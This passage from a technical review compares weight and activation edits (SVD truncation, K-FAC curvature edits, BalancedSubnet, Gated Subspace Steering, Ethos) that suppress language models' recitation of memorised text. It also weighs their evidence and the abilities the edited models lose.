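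They also measured how closely each edited model's ranking of the ten most likely next tokens agreed with the original model's, where 1 means complete agreement. The 7B model scored 0.97 after the BSN edit and 0.91 after the SVD edit. BSN thus changed this ranking less, even though it raised perplexity more.

After the SVD edit, the 7B model could still recite the start of a few well-known texts. Given the words "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley, of number four", it continued the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter novel just as the unedited model did. It also continued the preamble to the US Constitution correctly. The paper prints only about 50 characters of each continuation, so the models may have diverged later.

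These examples fit the toy memory's prediction that truncation should spare heavily repeated text. But two examples can't confirm it, particularly as the edited 1B model still recited the preamble but soon departed from the novel. A proper test would compare whether each passage survives with how many copies of it are in Dolma. Dolma is open, so researchers could run this test, but Merullo and colleagues did not.

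Merullo and colleagues looked for dropped function words, such as "the" and "of", and incoherent text in about 20 printed continuations from each edited model, and saw only two cases after the SVD edit. This makes it less likely that truncation stops recitation mainly by making the model drop such words, though a single misplaced word is enough to fail the exact test.

The SVD edit did less well on the 1B model. It did about as well as BSN on Dolma, but raised perplexity by 16%, compared with 10% for BSN. It was still better than BSN on the quotes, though it left 39.6% of them intact. Merullo and colleagues don't give the layer or the pruning ratios for this edit. The two models were also tested on different passages, because each was tested on text it had memorised. The weaker result could therefore come from the smaller model, the settings or the passages.

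The 1B scores on Dolma may also slightly overstate how well the edits work. Merullo and colleagues collected 650 passages for this model, 525 for training and 125 for validation, and write that the published scores come from the validation passages. However, the unedited model's exact score is 98.46%, which matches 640 out of 650 passages and is impossible with 125. The K-FAC edit's 2.8% also fits 650 passages but not 125. If the scores cover all 650, they include passages that Merullo and colleagues used to train or tune the edits.

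### Why BalancedSubnet transfers poorly to the quotes

*Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) introduced BSN, which uses a forget set of memorised passages and a retain set of ordinary text to learn a mask that switches individual weights on or off. An on/off switch has no useful derivative, so training adjusts a score for each weight and sets the switch from that score. A straight-through estimator updates the score as though the switch were smooth. The training objective favours switching off weights that the model needs for the forget set and penalises switching off those it needs for the retain set. An earlier version, Subnet, lacked this penalty and tended to remove weights that the model also needed for other text.

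For OLMo-2 7B, Merullo and colleagues trained the mask for five passes over the data, with a sparsity ratio of 0.0015. If this is the share of feed-forward weights switched off, it amounts to several million weights. Training can fit such a mask closely to the 500 passages in its forget set, and the objective doesn't reward suppressing anything else. The mask will suppress other memorised text only if that text depends on the same weights. An SVD edit has far fewer settings (a layer and one ratio for each matrix) and can't target particular passages, so its effect on recitation is more likely to carry over to other text.

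The printed samples support this account. After seven of the ten memorised prefixes, the 7B model edited with BSN soon began repeating the word "measure". Two of the three exceptions were the Bible verses, which are closer to famous quotes than to the web pages that make up most of the sample. The mask may have taught the model to produce nonsense in response to a certain kind of text, though ten examples are too few to be sure. The nonsense also appeared after some ordinary prompts. For example, the model completed "The opposite of up is" with "down" and then repeated "measure".

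Sources conflict on whether BSN had already seen the Dolma passages in the test. The paper describes the validation half as separate from the half used to train BSN. Goodfire's own summary of the research, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, describes the Dolma validation set as memorised sequences that both BSN and the K-FAC edit "had been trained on". If the paper is right, BSN's 6.0% means that it worked well on new passages from the same source and failed only on a different kind of text. Otherwise, the 6.0% measures only how well BSN suppressed the passages it was trained to suppress. The paper's account is more detailed and probably more reliable, but the size of the SVD edit's advantage depends on which account is correct.

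BSN's performance also varies widely with its tuning. In Pythia-6.9B, Sakarvadia and colleagues used it to cut recitation from 89.3% to 6.5%, while perplexity rose from 19.5 to 22.7. When Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) ran BSN on the same model for *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, recitation fell only to 86.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, they cut recitation from 52.9% to 5.9%, but perplexity rose from 21.8 to 31.5. In Sakarvadia and colleagues' study, that model's perplexity rose by only about one point. Merullo and colleagues searched a wider range of settings than BSN's developers had recommended, but they compared the SVD edit with one tuned version of BSN, and another version might have done better.

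### The role of known memorised passages

The SVD calculation needs no forget set because it uses only the weights, but someone still has to choose the layer and decide how much to delete. Merullo and colleagues present the lack of a forget set as an important advantage of both the K-FAC and SVD edits, though they acknowledge in a footnote that the search for layers to edit requires known memorised sequences. Goodfire likewise says the researchers used a small set of memorised data to decide where to apply the K-FAC edit and how aggressively.

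An SVD edit is much less demanding than BSN in the examples it needs. A developer could tune the edit on memorised text that is easy to find, such as famous speeches, and hope that it also suppresses private text that nobody has identified. The results on the quotes partly support this idea, because the quotes were not used in tuning. But quotes are public text with many copies, and the experiment did not test whether the edit works on personal details that appear only a few times in the training data.

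Merullo and colleagues also don't explain how they tuned the SVD edit. They write that they used one half of the Dolma passages to train BSN and tune the K-FAC edit, and the other half to validate both, but they don't say whether they did the same for the SVD edit. They call their SVD settings the best without listing the alternatives. If they chose these settings by their results on the validation half, the score of 3.0% would be somewhat too good, because the best result of many trials is usually partly luck. This effect would probably be small, with 500 passages and only a few settings to adjust, and it wouldn't affect the results on the quotes.

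A developer who wanted to edit another model would have to repeat the search, because the right layer and ratios may differ. Staats and colleagues found that the small components that hold learned structure are not in the same projections in every model. Among language models, Merullo and colleagues tested SVD edits only on OLMo-2. They also edited an image classifier trained with 10% random labels, which reduced the share of memorised labels it reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. This suggests that truncation can suppress memorisation in different kinds of network, but a classifier needs to recall only one label per image.

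### Missing controls and replications

A damaged model recites less, whatever the cause of the damage. To test whether the smallest singular components are specially connected with recitation, researchers would need to compare deleting them with other changes that harm ordinary prediction equally. For example, they could add random noise to the same matrices until perplexity reached 22.49, then count the passages the model still recited. Merullo and colleagues report no such control.

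In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) tested a different edit, which switches off attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. In one experiment, they started with 20,000 sequences that Pythia-2.8B had memorised, each with a prefix and a suffix of 32 tokens. They trained a set of switches to find heads that the model didn't need for predicting Wikipedia text, and turned off 396 of its 1,024 heads. Afterwards, the model recited only 2,875 of the sequences, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text improved slightly, from 7.56 to 7.32.

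Turning off the same number of heads at random left the model still reciting 4,326 sequences, averaged over five attempts. Random deletion therefore stopped 78% of the recitation, compared with 86% for the careful selection. The two edits look similar by that measure alone, but random deletion also raised perplexity to 18.30, so the model was much worse at predicting any text.

The SVD edit raised the perplexity of OLMo-2 7B by 18%, far less than this random deletion did, so it probably doesn't reduce recitation just by breaking the model. The comparison with BSN also supports this, because BSN raised perplexity more but left more text intact in both sets. But neither comparison shows what an equally damaging random change to layer 21 would do. Long exact suffixes are fragile, and even a moderate disturbance could break many of them.

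Nobody seems to have independently replicated the SVD edit on memorised text as of December 2026. The closest attempt is omrifahn's Hugging Face project *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, which aims to reproduce the K-FAC edit on OLMo-2 1B, without the SVD comparison. The recitation and perplexity figures in its description are targets taken from Merullo and colleagues' paper, and the project reports no measurements of its own. Its instructions also name a first-generation OLMo model instead of OLMo-2.

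In 2026, other researchers tested new ways of suppressing recitation but did not try SVD truncation. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, changed what individual hidden units write to the residual stream. Their main test used the first-generation OLMo-7B, and they compared their method mostly with other edits to individual units. Zhang and colleagues apply SVD to a matrix built from activations and gradients to find directions for correcting the activations while the model runs, and they leave the weights unchanged. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro compared their selection of heads only with random selections.

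The OLMo-2 experiment is therefore still the only direct measurement of how much recitation an SVD edit stops. OLMo-2 and Dolma are open, and Merullo and colleagues have released code for their paper, so other researchers could repeat the test and add the missing control with modest resources.

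## Are singular vectors the right directions to remove?

An SVD edit ranks a matrix's components by singular value, so it needs only the weights. The ranking doesn't reflect which inputs reach the matrix or how much its output affects the model's predictions. Merullo and colleagues designed the K-FAC edit to use both kinds of information. It suppressed recitation about as well as the SVD edit in OLMo-2 7B, and did better in the 1B model and in an image classifier.

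### Choosing directions from data

The average squared output of a singular component over many inputs is sᵢ² times the average of (vᵢ·x)². A component with singular value 5 contributes 25 if its average (vᵢ·x)² is 1, while a component with singular value 1 contributes 100 if its average is 100. Truncation would delete the second component first, although it contributes four times as much.

A large output may have little effect on the model's predictions, because later layers may make little use of it. Gradients measure how much a small change in the output would change the loss. *Two For The Price Of One* (2026) describes a compression method that weights each error in the compressed matrix by how strongly a sample of text activates the affected inputs and how sensitive the loss is to the affected outputs. Compression aims to preserve a model's behaviour on typical text, but the same statistics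 could help to suppress recitation if memorised text depends on connections that typical text hardly uses.

### The K-FAC edit

K-FAC stands for Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature, a method that Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 for training neural networks. Representing the full curvature of one gate projection in OLMo-2 7B would take a table with a row and a column for each of its 45 million weights, or about two quadrillion entries. K-FAC approximates this table using two matrices with about 138 million entries in total.

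To compute them, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens of training text through the model. At each position they recorded x, the vector entering the weight matrix W, and g, the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of Wx. They computed this loss for a token drawn from the model's own predictions, so the method needs no labels. The activation covariance A is the average of xxᵀ, and the gradient covariance G is the average of ggᵀ. (Neither is a covariance in the strict sense, because the calculation doesn't subtract the mean.)

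The next step finds the main directions of each matrix:

A = U_A diag(μ) U_Aᵀ, G = U_G diag(λ) U_Gᵀ

The columns of U_A are input directions qⱼ, all at right angles to each other, and μⱼ is the average squared activation along qⱼ. The columns of U_G are output directions pᵢ, and λᵢ is the average squared gradient along pᵢ. Rewriting W in these directions gives a matrix of coefficients:

C = U_Gᵀ W U_A, with entries C_ij = pᵢᵀWqⱼ

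Each coefficient measures how strongly W passes a signal from input direction qⱼ to output direction pᵢ. Every input direction can feed every output direction here, whereas an SVD pairs each input direction with only one output direction, so a gate projection has 45 million coefficients instead of 4,096 singular values.

The product λᵢμⱼ is called the curvature mass of the pair, and it estimates how sharply the average loss rises when that coefficient changes. The edit keeps pairs in descending order of curvature mass until they account for a chosen share of the total. It sets all the other coefficients to zero and converts the result back into an ordinary weight matrix:

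W_edited = U_G (C ⊙ M) U_Aᵀ

The entries of M are 1 for pairs that the edit keeps and 0 for pairs that it deletes.

As an example, let λ = (4, 1) and μ = (3, 1), and let W be the earlier matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). Suppose the p and q directions lie along the coordinate axes, so that C equals W.

| Pair (i, j) | Curvature mass λᵢμⱼ | Coefficient C_ij | 60% threshold | 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
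| (1, 1) | 12 | 3 | kept | kept |
| (1, 2) | 4 | 1 | deleted | kept |
| (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | deleted | deleted |
| (2, 2) | 1 | 3 | deleted | deleted |

The total mass is 20. A 60% threshold requires a mass of 12, which the pair (1, 1) supplies on its own. An 80% threshold requires 16, so the edit also keeps (1, 2).

The 80% edit leaves a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (0, 0). Its squared difference from W is 10, compared with 4 for the rank-one SVD truncation, whose rows are (2, 2) and (2, 2). But the K-FAC estimate of the rise in average loss is lower for the 80% edit. Near a minimum of that loss, the estimate is half the sum of λᵢμⱼ times the squared change in each coefficient, which is 6 for the 80% edit and 10 for the SVD truncation. The 60% edit, which keeps a single coefficient, also has a lower estimate than the SVD truncation, at 8.

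The K-FAC edit doesn't make the least damaging deletions either, because its ranking leaves out the size of the coefficients. Keeping both 3s and deleting both 1s would raise the estimated loss by only 3.5, which would be better for compression but perhaps not for suppressing recitation. A large coefficient with a low curvature mass is a strong connection that typical text hardly uses, and a rare memorised passage might rely on such connections. Merullo and colleagues did not compare the two rankings on memorised text.

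The paper reports that its edited matrices keep full rank and that no dropped function words were seen. But the selection rule doesn't guarantee full rank, and in the example both thresholds leave a matrix of rank one. A gate projection can keep full rank only if each of its 4,096 input directions belongs to at least one surviving pair, and the paper doesn't report how many pairs survive.

K-FAC also simplifies the curvature by multiplying separate averages for activations and gradients, although the true value depends on how the two occur together. *Under the Influence* (2026), which evaluates methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, explains that λᵢμⱼ is therefore only an approximation, even in K-FAC's own directions. The EK-FAC variant corrects these values with one more pass over the data.

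This error could matter for memorised text. Suppose one position in 1,000 has an activation of size 1 along a certain input direction, and only those positions have a gradient, also of size 1, along a certain output direction. The true average curvature of the pair is one in 1,000, but K-FAC multiplies the two averages and gets one in a million. The approximation would therefore rank passage-specific connections lower. If this happens in real models, estimating curvature more accurately could make the edit less effective at suppressing recitation.

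### Sharp for one passage, flat on average

Earlier research found that the loss on an individual memorised example tends to have high curvature. If a model relies on precisely tuned weights to reproduce an exact sequence, a small change to them can greatly increase its loss on that sequence. Yet the K-FAC edit removes low-curvature directions, when this finding seems to suggest removing high-curvature ones.

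This happens because the edit uses curvature averaged over many passages. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 passages, and the model has memorised each one using a different direction in its weights. Along each of these directions, the curvature is 100 for the passage memorised there and 0 for the other 999. Another direction, used for grammar, has a curvature of 1 for every passage. The average curvature is then 100/1,000 = 0.1 along each memorised direction and 1 along the grammar direction, so a memorised direction is ten times flatter than the grammar direction on average, even though it is a hundred times sharper for its own passage.

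Averaging dilutes passage-specific curvature. Merullo and colleagues write that this curvature largely cancels, but that is less accurate because K-FAC approximates the Fisher information matrix, to which no passage can make a negative contribution. This matrix measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to its weights.

The same arithmetic suggests that the K-FAC edit should spare heavily repeated text, as truncation does in the toy memory. If 50 of the 1,000 passages were copies of one lyric, its direction would have an average curvature of 5, well above that of the shared direction. The edit should also delete rarely used connections unrelated to recitation, which fits Goodfire's description of low curvature as a sign of "memorized content and other rarely-used patterns".

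Some of the earlier studies measured curvature with respect to the input rather than the weights, so they are only indirect evidence about weight directions. Text that a model recites very confidently may also contribute little to the Fisher matrix. When the model is almost certain of the next token, a token sampled from its predictions is nearly always the expected one, so the gradient is close to zero. In a choice between two tokens, the curvature with respect to the difference in their scores is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. This is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only about 0.001 when p is 99.9%. Memorised text could therefore rank low partly because the model is so sure of it, not only because of averaging.

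*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026) tested the averaging argument in networks small enough for the researchers to compute each layer's exact Fisher matrix. They added 500 images of random noise, with random labels, to the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 and trained an image classifier to fit them all. When they kept only about 45 of the highest-curvature directions in the first layer, accuracy was nearly full on the photographs but less than 30% on the noise images. This suggests the separation doesn't depend on K-FAC's errors. In the last layer, accuracy on the two groups rose together as the researchers kept more directions, so no cut-off separated them.

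The results also depended on the data used to compute the Fisher matrix. In another experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. When they computed the matrix from correctly labelled images alone, high-curvature directions in a late layer favoured the correctly labelled images over the mislabelled ones. This separation was weaker when the sample included wrong labels, and it broke down when they used this mixed sample to edit the whole network. By analogy, the K-FAC edit might work best in a language model if the text used to estimate A and G contains little memorised text.

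Another experiment used a small transformer that had to solve artificial regression problems from examples in the prompt and had overfitted to its training problems. Keeping only high-curvature directions in a feed-forward block improved its performance on new problems, closing about half the gap to the best earlier checkpoint. The same edit to attention made performance worse. These results support applying the K-FAC edit to feed-forward blocks, although the experiment involved no memorised text.

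### Which directions memorised text activates

Before editing OLMo-2, Merullo and colleagues checked whether memorised and ordinary text activate different directions. They sorted the input directions of each decomposition into bands, such as the top 10% and the bottom 50%. For each band, they divided the average activation on memorised text by the average on ordinary text. A ratio above 1 means the band activates more strongly on memorised text.

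In layer 22 of the 7B model, the bottom 50% of the K-FAC directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised text than to ordinary text. The top 10% responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text, and the bands in between followed the same order. The ratio of memorised to ordinary response was therefore about 1.55 times as high in the bottom band as in the top band. This is a clear tendency, but both bands respond to both kinds of text, so deleting the bottom one is bound to affect ordinary text too.

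The singular vectors showed no such order. Apart from the gate projection around layer 20, their bands differed strongly only in the last layer, where the top 10% responded 26% more strongly to memorised text. This is the opposite of what the small-component hypothesis predicts, and truncating the smallest components in that layer would keep the directions that favour memorised text.

These ratios are limited evidence because they measure only the input side of each matrix, and gradients affect only the order of the K-FAC directions. A strong response along a direction also doesn't prove that recitation depends on it, since only an edit can test that.

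Merullo and colleagues suggest that SVD edits may work because singular vectors happen to line up with curvature, as they would if a matrix were most sensitive to the directions in which its inputs are largest. They didn't test this directly. Staats and colleagues found that some of the smallest components align with the main activation directions, which counts against this explanation as a general rule.

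In an image classifier trained with some random labels, the top 10% of K-FAC directions in the last layer responded more than twice as strongly to ordinary images as to memorised ones. The singular vectors again showed no such pattern. Merullo and colleagues also trained versions of the classifier with different amounts of weight decay. More decay usually separated the K-FAC bands more sharply, with a large jump at about the standard setting. It also separated the singular vectors, but much less.

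### Suppression by the two edits

In OLMo-2 7B, the K-FAC edit changes the gate and up projections in layers 23, 24 and 25, and keeps 60% of the curvature mass in each matrix. Merullo and colleagues tested thresholds from 60% to 90% and combinations of up to three layers, and chose the threshold that removes the most and the largest number of layers.

| Model | Edit | Dolma passages recited | Quotes recited | Perplexity |
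|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| OLMo-2 7B | SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| OLMo-2 1B | K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| OLMo-2 1B | SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |

In the 7B model, the SVD and curvature edits are practically tied. Their quote counts differ by about seven out of 512, and the SVD edit has slightly lower perplexity. This comparison doesn't show that curvature identifies memorised text much better than singular values do.

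In the 1B model, the K-FAC edit leaves far fewer quotes intact than the SVD edit and raises perplexity slightly less. The difference in quotes is very unlikely to be due to chance. This favours choosing directions from data, particularly for text that the researchers hadn't used to tune the edits. But the SVD edit may have been less well tuned.

The 7B comparison also doesn't isolate the choice of directions, because the K-FAC edit changes six matrices across three layers and the SVD edit changes three matrices in one layer. A cleaner test would apply both edits to the same matrices, adjust the edits until they raised perplexity equally, and then compare how much memorised text the model still recites.

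Merullo and colleagues came closer to such a test with the image classifier, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. They trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with random labels on 10% of the images. Both edits changed the first and last feed-forward blocks. The K-FAC edit kept 75% of the curvature mass, while the SVD edit kept 5% of the singular components.

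| Edit | Random labels still reproduced | True labels recovered | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| SVD | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| K-FAC | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

The second column of figures shows how often the model gave the randomly labelled images their true labels instead. Both edits suppressed memorisation equally, but the K-FAC edit preserved more of the model's ability to recognise what was in the images. It also improved accuracy on new images by 4.7 percentage points, though accuracy remained below the 77.2% of a model trained without random labels.

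This is the strongest evidence that singular vectors are not the best directions to remove. The choice of blocks could have favoured the K-FAC edit, but that edit also generally did better when the researchers edited one block at a time. The advantage may not carry over to language models, because a model that stops giving a photograph's wrong label can give the true one instead, whereas a memorised passage has no other correct continuation.

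The K-FAC edit also has practical drawbacks, since it needs a sample of suitable text and a backward pass through the model. Goodfire calls the method "not yet mature" and warns that it can be heavy-handed and still miss some memorised text.

### Correcting activations at selected tokens

SVD and K-FAC edits change how a matrix responds at every token, but only some tokens in a passage require memorisation to predict. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a sentence containing someone's phone number. Any competent language model can predict "is" after "phone number", but only a model that has seen the number is likely to continue with the right digits.

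Gated Subspace Steering leaves the weights unchanged and corrects the activations at one layer while the model runs. To find positions where memorisation may help, the method compares the model with a reference model less exposed to the text, such as an early checkpoint. Positions where the main model gives the true token a higher probability than the reference model does count as high-signal, and the rest count as background. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the top 10% of positions accounted for 30% to 89% of the total gain in log-probability, counting only positions with a gain.

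The method then builds two matrices from the activation vectors h:

- M is the sum of hgᵀ over the high-signal positions, where g is now the gradient of the average log-probability of the true tokens at those positions.
- B is the average of hhᵀ over the background positions, plus a small constant on the diagonal.

M identifies activations that help the model predict the high-signal tokens. However, some directions have large activations in all text, and correcting them would disturb ordinary predictions. Whitening compensates by rescaling M according to B. The method factors B as LLᵀ and computes an SVD of L⁻¹M. Each left singular vector, multiplied by the transpose of L⁻¹, becomes a detector u, and the matching right singular vector becomes a correction direction v.

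At each token where the absolute value of u·h exceeds a threshold, the program replaces h with h − β(u·h)v, where β sets the strength of the correction. This method still uses singular vectors, but takes them from a matrix that describes the model's behaviour on selected text rather than from the weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested the whitened version on TinyMem, a set of small models built for research on memorisation. It reduced recitation to zero in all four main settings. In one language model, recitation fell from 17.6% to zero, while perplexity rose from 57.7 to 63.1. In one arithmetic model, it fell from 34.6% to zero with almost no loss of accuracy. This result depended on the data used to build M. With the same SVD step but random positions, the arithmetic model still recited 18.4% of the sequences, and with only background positions it recited 34.8%, no improvement on the unedited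 model.

In the TinyMem language model, applying the correction at every token, without the gate, also eliminated recitation but left perplexity 2.4 to 4.1 points higher than the gated version did.

The Pythia experiments used a version that omits whitening and subtracts a matrix for background positions from the one for high-signal positions. This version reduced recitation of 40-token suffixes from 89.3% to 7.0% in Pythia-6.9B and from 52.9% to 6.9% in Pythia-2.8B. Perplexity rose by 50% and 30% respectively, compared with 18% for the SVD edit in OLMo-2 7B. The models and passages differ, but these results give no reason to think the gated method does less damage in a large pretrained model.

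The gate was also not very selective. In a separate test on Pythia-2.8B, it activated at least once in 97% of memorised passages and 78% of ordinary ones. Requiring two activations in a row reduced the figure for ordinary passages to 50% and kept most of the suppression. But in a version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on maths problems, this stricter rule kept only about a third of the suppression.

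Repeated text was again harder to suppress. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on 100 fictional personal records. With three copies of each record in the training data, a strong correction reduced the number they could extract in full from 77 to one, but accuracy on maths problems fell from 61% to 22%. With eight copies, the same setting left 84 of the 100 records extractable.

Gated Subspace Steering can suppress memorised text but can't remove it, because it doesn't change the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the correction.

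### Singular vectors of fine-tuning changes and gradients

Another way to use data is to fine-tune the model on the text it should forget and look at how the weights change. *Ethos* (Gao, Niu and colleagues, 2024) starts with an SVD of the original weight matrix, W = USVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are the singular vectors and S holds the singular values. It then computes UᵀΔV, which expresses the weight change Δ from fine-tuning in the original singular directions, and sets the small entries to zero. It converts the result back and subtracts a multiple of it from W. The assumption is that large entries represent unwanted knowledge and small ones general knowledge.

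Gao and colleagues tested this method on memorised text, using two GPT-Neo models and 15,000 sequences from the Pile, each with a prefix and a suffix of 50 tokens. For comparison, they also tested negation, which subtracts a multiple of the whole change Δ without using SVD. The table shows their stronger setting for each method.

| Model | Edit | Suffixes recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
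| GPT-Neo 125M | None | 16.8% | 21.9 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | Negation | 1.0% | 25.6 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | Ethos | 1.0% | 25.7 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | None | 44.7% | 11.3 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Negation | 3.8% | 11.8 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Ethos | 4.4% | 11.8 |

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that filtering the change through singular vectors brought no significant advantage. Both methods suppressed recitation well but require the memorised passages in advance.

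Ethos did better than negation at reducing toxic language, but most of its advantage came from first fine-tuning the model on similar but harmless text, not from the SVD filter, which uses the singular directions of the original weights. In a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, negation raised perplexity from 12.5 to 16.6. With the harmless text, perplexity was 12.7 without the filter and 12.6 with it. With the filter but no harmless text, it was again 16.6.

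*SEMU* (Sendera, Struski et al., 2025) applies SVD to a gradient instead of the weight matrix W. It computes the gradient of a loss that rewards forgetting chosen examples, and keeps the r largest singular components. The edited matrix is W + U_r R V_rᵀ, where U_r and V_r hold the corresponding singular directions. Training adjusts only the small r × r matrix R, which limits the edit to directions that matter for the chosen examples.

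Sendera and colleagues tested SEMU on image classification and image generation, and left language models to future work, so their experiments provide no evidence about memorised text. One of their results shows that a small edit can preserve a model's abilities without making it forget much. They tried to make a classifier forget a random 10% of its training images, while training only about 1.2% as many parameters as the original model has. Its accuracy on new images nearly matched that of a model retrained without that 10%. But it still correctly classified 97.5% of the images it was meant to forget, compared with 73.5% for the retrained model.

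## What abilities does the model lose?

Merullo and colleagues tested OLMo-2 7B on knowledge, mathematics and reasoning after the K-FAC edit and after BSN, but they report no such tests for the SVD edit. For that edit they give only an 18% rise in perplexity, a score for agreement with the original model's token rankings, and some sample outputs. Estimates of which abilities it damages therefore have to be based on the K-FAC results and on research on SVD compression.

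### Token rankings and sample text

The SVD and K-FAC edits both scored 0.91 for agreement with the original rankings. The score measures how many of the edited model's ten most likely tokens at each position were also in the original model's top ten, with most of the weight on the highest places. For example, new tokens in sixth and eighth place would give a score of 0.91. Swapping the first and second tokens would not affect the score, although it would change the model's output under greedy decoding. The result therefore shows that the top ten tokens are mostly the same after editing, but not how often the most likely token has changed.

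Low-rank truncation can also make a model drop function words or write incoherently while barely changing its benchmark scores. In the clearest SVD sample, the prompt was the opening of a Bible verse. The unedited model continued "he had found one pearl of great price", while the edited one wrote "he a pearl of great price". In another verse, the edited model interrupted a sentence about a wedding with the reference "Luke 14:16-18". Both faults appeared where the model failed to reproduce memorised text, and its answers to ordinary prompts read normally. But the printed samples are too short to show whether it can still write a coherent paragraph. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may need further training to recover its full range of expression.

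### Benchmarks after the K-FAC edit

The table gives the accuracy of OLMo-2 7B in per cent.

| Test | What the model has to do | Unedited | K-FAC | BSN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Solve school-level maths word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, maths part | Answer harder multiple-choice maths questions | 23.4 | 15.8 | 22.6 |
| PopQA | Recall facts without a source | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
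| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions without a source | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| TriviaQA-Open | Answer trivia questions with the relevant article in the prompt | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| OpenBookQA with fact | Answer science questions with the key fact in the prompt | 88.8 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.3 | 85.4 | 85.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Solve 27 kinds of mostly reasoning problem | 49.9 | 47.5 | 46.3 |

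The K-FAC edit reduced the model's score by a third on GSM8K and by about a quarter on PopQA. It did much less harm when the prompt contained the answer. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell by 13 points without the article in the prompt and by 4 points with it, so the edited model could still find and use information that it had become worse at recalling.

BSN raised perplexity more than the K-FAC edit did but damaged arithmetic and factual recall far less. Two edits can therefore result in similar perplexity but quite different abilities, so the SVD edit's 18% rise in perplexity doesn't show which abilities the edit harmed.

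Most of the loss on BIG-Bench Hard came from two tasks that require counting or calculation. Accuracy fell from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects and from 29.2% to 11.6% on multi-step arithmetic. The other 25 tasks lost about one point on average. On MMLU-Pro, the maths score fell by a third, while the computer science score stayed at 26%. Scores also fell more in chemistry, physics and business, where questions often involve calculation, than in law or history.

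Some reasoning scores rose, but the evidence for a real improvement is weak. The largest gain was on Boolean expressions (combinations of true and false), from 76.4% to 81.2%. The scores move in steps of 0.4 points, which implies 250 questions and a net gain of 12 correct answers. Merullo and colleagues print one of the corrected answers as an example of better reasoning. The edited model correctly answers "False" to the problem "False or not (True) and False", but it gets there through two mistakes. Its working evaluates "False or not (True)" first, despite just having stated the rule that "and" comes before "or", and wrongly evaluates that part as true.

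### The sheep problem

One GSM8K problem shows the damage to arithmetic more precisely. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. How many sheep do the three cities have together?

The unedited model calculates that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse 160, then adds 20 + 80 + 160 to get 260. After the K-FAC edit, the model writes the same solution word for word, including both multiplications and the expression for the final sum, but gives the total as 220. It still sets up the problem correctly and makes its only error in the last addition.

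Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire take this and similar examples to mean that the lower maths scores come largely from arithmetic errors. They caution that not every pair of solutions is so similar, and they don't count how many wrong answers follow this pattern. Accuracy also fell sharply on SimpleMath, their set of two-digit additions and subtractions. This is better evidence, because these problems have no story for the model to misunderstand.

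### Why rarer facts fall further

Merullo and colleagues also tested the K-FAC edit on 26 kinds of fact, such as the largest city of a country or the lead singer of a band. Accuracy on these two common kinds changed by only a few points, but accuracy on company chief executives, one of the rarest kinds, fell by 78% relative to the unedited model.

The averaging that exposes rare memorised passages to the edit can also explain why the model loses facts. A connection that helps the model name one company's chief executive matters for very few tokens, so its average curvature is low and the edit can delete it, even though the connection is needed to answer that question.

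The ordering by frequency is only approximate. Merullo and colleagues took it from an earlier study of the first-generation OLMo, which had different training data. That study ranked relations by how simply the model represents them, which tends to follow frequency. Chief executives change, so the training data probably contain conflicting answers, which could also make these facts fragile.

It is unclear whether an SVD edit has the same effect. Truncation deletes rare associations first in the toy memory, but LASER helped GPT-J most with its rarest facts.

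### Losses in models compressed with SVD

Compression researchers have tested SVD truncation on a wide range of abilities, though they usually truncate matrices throughout the model. In *AA-SVD*, Sinha and Fleuret (2026) did this to LLaMA-7B, reducing the storage for its matrices to 80% of the original. With plain truncation, average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests fell from 55% to 31%, about chance level, and perplexity rose from 5.7 to roughly 20,000. *LACE-SVD* (2026) reports a similar collapse in all four models tested at this level of compression.

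Sinha and Fleuret truncated matrices in all 32 layers of LLaMA-7B, so each layer after the first received inputs that earlier cuts had already distorted. This is the main difference from the SVD edit to OLMo-2 7B. These failures did not come from unusually severe cuts to each matrix. The feed-forward projections have the same shape in both models, and 80% storage leaves each of LLaMA-7B's with about 2,390 of its 4,096 components. The OLMo-2 edit leaves the gate in layer 21 with only 2,048.

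Much of the damage was repairable. When Sinha and Fleuret chose the truncation to preserve each matrix's output on sample text, accuracy was 45% instead of 31%. Adjusting the remaining weights in each layer to match the original layer's output raised it to 50%, even starting from plain truncation. Safari and Hutter (2026) made a smaller repair in *SVD-Surgeon*, changing only the surviving singular values to compensate for the deleted ones. This reduced perplexity from 53.2 to 23.4 in OPT-6.7B compressed by 60% with a data-aware method, but made almost no difference at 20% compression. They measured only perplexity, so their results don't show which abilities came back.

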